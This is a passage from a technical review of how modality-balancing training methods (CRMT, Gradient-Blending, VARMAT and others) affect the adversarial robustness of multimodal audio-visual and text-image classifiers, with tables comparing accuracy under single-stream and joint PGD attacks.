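|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 26.8% | 43.1% | 5.6% |
| Gradient-Blending | 34.4% | 20.5% | 17.4% |
| OGM | 27.0% | 37.7% | 6.9% |
| PMR | 33.1% | 29.2% | 5.9% |

On Kinetics-Sounds, Gradient-Blending and PMR raised robust accuracy by 6 to 8 points, while OGM left it about the same. On VGGSound, only Gradient-Blending changed it much. On UCF101, all three methods lowered robust accuracy. Gradient-Blending more than halved it, although it raised clean accuracy from 74.2% to 78.4%.

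Yang, Wei and colleagues attribute Gradient-Blending's successes to its extra single-stream losses, which should widen the weaker stream's margin, but they don't explain the fall on UCF101. Such a fall is consistent with the safe-radius theorem, because a wider margin may come with a more sensitive encoder. In the earlier worked example, the two streams contribute 5 and 1 to the lead and have indicators of 6 and 1. Suppose training triples stream 2's margin but also makes that margin eight times as sensitive to the input.

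| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the right class | 6 | 8 |
| Indicators of streams 1 and 2 | 6 and 1 | 6 and 8 |
| Lower bound for an attack on stream 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Lower bound for an attack on stream 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Lower bound for an attack on both | 0.99 | 0.8 |

The network is more balanced and more confident on clean data, but it is easier to attack through both streams together, and stream 2 is now the weaker stream. So balancing may have changed which stream an attacker should perturb on UCF101. An attack on both streams can't show whether it did, and Yang, Wei and colleagues report single-stream attacks mainly for Kinetics-Sounds.

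Some of their other results show that clean accuracy can rise while robustness falls on this dataset. With a third stream added, a CRMT network trained from scratch had 56.4% clean accuracy and 43.1% under PGD. Starting from encoders pretrained on ordinary images raised clean accuracy to 85.1% but lowered accuracy under PGD to 26.2%.

Methods other than balancing also lowered robust accuracy on UCF101. A defence by Tian and Xu lowered it to 24.3%, and mixup, which trains the network on blends of examples, lowered it to 19.2%, though both are supposed to improve robustness. PGD was unusually ineffective against the jointly trained network. Gradient-Blending's disadvantage was much smaller under the one-step attack, FGM, with 43.2% accuracy compared with 50.6% for joint training.

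More balance also didn't guarantee more robustness on Kinetics-Sounds. UME-MMA, which combines separately trained streams, had 53.3% accuracy without vision and 46.7% without audio. RMTL, which adds single-stream tasks, was less balanced, with 50.2% without vision and 29.9% without audio. Yet RMTL did slightly better under a PGD attack on both streams, with 34.5% accuracy compared with 31.3% for UME-MMA.

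### How CRMT training works

Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) tries to correct both problems that Yang, Wei and colleagues attribute to preference: the neglected stream's small margin and the preferred stream's large indicator. It begins by changing the output layer. In an ordinary network, the same weights determine a stream's margin and its influence on the decision, so adjusting one disturbs the other. CRMT gives each stream class vectors $\tilde W_k^{(m)}$ that all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A separate weight $a_k^{(m)}$ controls how much the stream counts for class $k$:

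$$\tilde h_k(x) = a_k^{(1)} s_k^{(1)} + a_k^{(2)} s_k^{(2)} + \tilde b_k, \qquad s_k^{(m)} = \tilde W_k^{(m)}\phi^{(m)}(x^{(m)})$$

Training then has two steps. In the first, the network minimises the usual cross-entropy plus a multiple $\rho$ of

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{m=1}^{2} \frac{\sum_{k \ne y} \exp s_k^{(m)}}{\exp s_y^{(m)}}$$

The fraction is large for a stream that separates the right class poorly from the others, so the weaker stream dominates the sum. Suppose there are two classes, and audio alone scores the right one 3 higher while vision alone scores them equally. The fractions are then about 0.05 for audio and 1 for vision, and vision receives about 95% of the training signal from $L_1$. In a plain joint network with the same scores, the error shared by both encoders would be only 0.047. Before multiplication by $\rho$, $L_1$ gives vision about 20 times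 as strong a signal as the joint loss does. This signal also stays strong as audio improves, whereas the signal from the joint loss weakens.

But $L_1$ does not limit sensitivity. A network that classifies an example correctly can keep lowering $L_1$ by scaling up its features, which widens the margins and raises the Lipschitz constants in the same proportion.

The second step freezes the encoders and class vectors and adjusts only the weights $a_k^{(m)}$. It maximises the average of a lower bound on the size of a successful attack on both streams, where $\tilde\tau_k^{(m)}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the score $s_k^{(m)}$ and $j$ is the closest rival class:

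$$r(x) = \frac{\tilde h_y(x) - \tilde h_j(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{2}\big(a_y^{(m)}\tilde\tau_y^{(m)} + a_j^{(m)}\tilde\tau_j^{(m)}\big)^2}}$$

This step does take sensitivity into account, and a simplified version shows that it could change which stream an attacker should perturb. Give each stream a single weight $a_m$, let $\ell_m$ be the lead it provides at a weight of 1, let $\tau_m$ be the Lipschitz constant of that lead, and ignore the biases. For one input, the bound is highest when $a_m$ is proportional to $\ell_m/\tau_m^2$. Suppose stream 1 has a lead of 3 and a constant of 3, and stream 2 has a lead of 2 and a constant of 1.

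| Weights | Contributions | Bound, stream 1 attacked | Bound, stream 2 attacked | Bound, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 1.67 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 1/3 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.24 |

The weights that best resist a joint attack make stream 2 six times as influential as stream 1 per unit of score. Stream 1 is only three times as fragile as stream 2, so the better single-stream target switches from stream 1 to stream 2.

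On Kinetics-Sounds, the target didn't switch, possibly because the bounds are too loose or because the second step didn't move the weights far enough. Yang, Wei and colleagues found that the second step alone reduced the imbalance between the indicators only slightly, which they attribute to poorly trained features. The first step alone reduced it more, and the two together most. On UCF101, the new output layer alone didn't improve robustness, but each step did, especially against larger perturbations.

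CRMT also had less effect when the streams mixed before the output layer. In a network whose encoders exchange information partway through, it raised accuracy under a joint PGD attack from 32.1% to 33.6%. For a transformer trained on VGGSound, Yang, Wei and colleagues applied only CRMT's first step and attacked each stream separately. Accuracy went from 43.1% to 42.8% under a PGD attack on vision and from 22.8% to 23.7% under one on audio. Audio was therefore the better target on a second dataset too, before and after the training change, although they report no removal test for that network.

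CRMT couldn't balance the network on Food101, a dataset of food photographs with text. Removing the text cut the jointly trained network's accuracy from 82.2% to 5.0%, while removing the image cut it only to 78.3%. Attacking the image with PGD lowered accuracy more than removing it did, to 72.8%. With CRMT, accuracy was 7.6% without text and 73.1% under the image attack. Yang, Wei and colleagues attacked only the image because PGD needs continuous values. An attacker limited to continuous inputs would have to choose the image, however little the network relied on it.

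Other researchers have confirmed that CRMT can equalise the streams, but it can also make the whole network worse. *Modality Equilibrium Matters* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on CREMA-D, where the audio branch reached 57.0% and the visual branch 57.7%, compared with 54.8% and 39.0% under OGM-GE. On MVSA, a set of social-media posts labelled by sentiment, CRMT brought the text and image branches to 52.4% and 52.0%, but the whole network reached only 54.5%. Adding the streams' features gave 75.3% for text, 30.3% for images and 76.3% overall. CRMT balanced the MVSA branches largely by making the text branch worse, so neither branch would help a defender much if the other were attacked.

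### Training against sensitivity

Adversarial training targets sensitivity directly by training the network to classify perturbed examples correctly. Yang, Wei and colleagues tested a multimodal version on Kinetics-Sounds. The next table compares how unequally the networks rely on the streams with how unequally the streams withstand attack. The reliance gap is accuracy without vision minus accuracy without audio, so a positive gap means more reliance on audio. The attack gap is accuracy under PGD on vision minus accuracy under PGD on audio.

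| Training method | Reliance gap, in points | Attack gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 25.0 | 50.6 |
| Gradient-Blending | 5.3 | 49.9 |
| Mixup | 19.4 | 47.9 |
| Tian and Xu's defence | 22.7 | 26.2 |
| Adversarial training | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| CRMT-JT | −3.1 | 35.5 |
| CRMT with mixup | 0.6 | 38.4 |
| CRMT-AT | −7.9 | 23.4 |

Gradient-Blending nearly closed the reliance gap but left the attack gap unchanged. Adversarial training halved the attack gap, while the network still relied mostly on audio. Reliance and vulnerability could therefore change separately in these networks. This is stronger evidence against a fixed link between them than the fact that the best stream to attack stayed the same, though it comes from only one dataset and one budget.

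In the jointly trained network, attacked audio was worse than no audio. After adversarial training, even attacked audio helped: accuracy was 36.9% with it and 26.2% with no audio. The CRMT-AT network was more accurate under the same attack, at 46.4%, but would have reached 62.6% with the audio switched off. A system would therefore need to detect the attack and ignore the audio to get the full benefit of CRMT's stronger vision stream.

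How much CRMT adds to adversarial training depends on the dataset. It raised accuracy under PGD on both streams from 50.7% to 60.2% on Kinetics-Sounds, but only from 59.8% to 60.2% on UCF101 and from 40.9% to 41.4% on VGGSound. On Kinetics-Sounds, it also raised clean accuracy from 65.6% to 76.2%, and the attack on audio lowered accuracy by 29.8 points with CRMT and 28.7 without it. Much of the apparent gain in robustness on that dataset therefore comes from higher clean accuracy.

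Zhang, Zhao and colleagues penalise sensitivity more explicitly in a method called VARMAT. Their first-order estimate of a stream's vulnerability multiplies feature length by gradient length. VARMAT keeps the one-step attacks of fast adversarial training and adds a penalty on the gradient length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VARMAT}} = \mathcal{L}\big(f(x + \delta), y\big) + \beta \sum_m \big\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big\|$$

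$x_m$ again stands for the features of stream $m$ inside the network. The penalty covers every stream, but if all the gradients shrink by the same percentage, it falls most for the stream with the largest gradient. The method doesn't try to make the streams contribute equally.

It improved all four versions of fast adversarial training tested on CMU-MOSEI. At an attack strength of 0.5, robust accuracy under PGD with equal shares rose from 55.8–63.8% to 65.6–68.6%, while clean accuracy changed by at most about a point. On UR-FUNNY, the largest gain under PGD was from 41.2% to 59.6%. On AVMNIST, the best result was only 11.1%, up from 0.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.2%.

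After VARMAT training, an attacker would still gain by favouring some streams, though against a much more robust network. In single-stream attacks on CMU-MOSEI, VARMAT greatly improved the robustness of the most vulnerable streams and preserved that of the others. It apparently didn't make them equally vulnerable, because shifting the attack budget towards the streams with the largest vulnerability estimates still lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 to 7.4 points. This drop was smaller than before VARMAT training for three of the four networks, but for FGSM-RS it grew from 0.6 to 3.6 points.

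Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve robustness by focusing on the weakest stream. The table gives accuracy on CMU-MOSEI when a PGD attack of strength 0.5 perturbs all the streams.

| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on all streams, no penalty | 55.76% | 63.77% | 63.79% | 61.73% |
| The same, with a penalty on all streams (VARMAT) | 68.49% | 68.58% | 67.46% | 65.58% |
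| The same, with a penalty only on the stream that is currently most vulnerable | 62.63% | 66.79% | 65.15% | 63.45% |
| Attacks on video only | 51.88% | 59.96% | 62.76% | 64.98% |
| Attacks that favour the most vulnerable streams | 35.54% | 17.51% | 52.14% | 26.60% |

Training against attacks on video alone gave a less robust network in three cases out of four, even though video was the most vulnerable stream in the undefended network. The test attack changes all the streams, and this training did not cover text or audio. Penalising whichever stream was weakest at the time worked better, because the defence could switch streams when the weakest one changed, but penalising all the streams worked best.

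Training attacks that favoured the vulnerable streams gave the worst results of all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had expected problems because recent fast training methods reuse information about the previous epoch's perturbations, and the shifting budgets interfere with that. So the result is more a reason for caution about these training methods than an argument against defending weak streams.

One further variant scored well on a robustness measure without being robust. It penalised the whole vulnerability estimate, including feature length, and gave 73% to 76% accuracy under attack, better than VARMAT. But the attack budget was a fraction of feature length, so training could weaken the attack by shrinking the features. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues applied PGD to the inputs instead, at a strength of 0.1, these networks' accuracy fell to between 3% and 30%. VARMAT did better for all four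 training methods, though with FGSM-RS it still reached only 9.6%.

VARMAT's own penalty has the opposite weakness. If a network multiplies a stream's features by ten and divides the weights applied to them by ten, the gradient falls to a tenth, but the predictions and the effect of a proportional attack stay the same. The gains under proportional attacks show that training did more than rescale the features. Still, a smaller penalty doesn't prove that the stream is more robust, which can only be established by attacking that stream.

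### Newer methods and random noise

Many new balancing methods have appeared since 2025, but no published test appears to attack one stream at a time in a network trained with a method newer than CRMT. Much of the new work measures clean accuracy. *AIM* (2025), for example, reports gains over joint training of 13.85% on CREMA-D and 7.36% on Kinetics-Sounds. Researchers who test robustness usually remove streams or add random noise. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work to support the claim that imbalance makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but their own robustness test drops streams at random.

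*Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (Xu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the more useful stream instead of slowing it. The method scores each stream by how much its presence raises the log-probability of the right class, multiplied by an estimate of how much the stream can still improve. A softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to 1, and each encoder's gradient is multiplied by 1 plus its share, so shares of 0.7 and 0.3 give multipliers of 1.7 and 1.3. On AVE this gave 74.2% accuracy, compared with 72.2% without modulation, 72.5% with OGM's approach and 71.0% when the less useful stream was favoured.

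They call their robustness tests attacks, but the perturbations are Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise. On MVSA with heavy salt-and-pepper noise, their network reached 69.8%, compared with 61.0% for the best earlier method. The method also compresses each stream's features to discard redundant information, which may help against noise but do little against a perturbation that follows the gradient.

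Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGG*, object that methods such as OGM apply one coefficient to a whole batch, although noise may affect the sound in one example and the picture in the next. During training, their method discards any example in which either stream's features have an abnormal length. They also derive a certified radius from each stream's Lipschitz constant and the network's margin, but their method does not penalize the Lipschitz constants. Their experiments cover Gaussian noise, missing streams and natural imbalance.

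The Kinetics-Sounds results show that testing with noise is a poor substitute for testing with an attack. When Yang, Wei and colleagues added Gaussian noise to both streams, Gradient-Blending had 46.2% accuracy and PMR 48.0%, both worse than the 52.5% of joint training. Under PGD on both streams, both methods did better than joint training. A defender who relied on the noise test would have wrongly ranked them below joint training for robustness to attack, and the test would not have shown that audio was still the stream to perturb.
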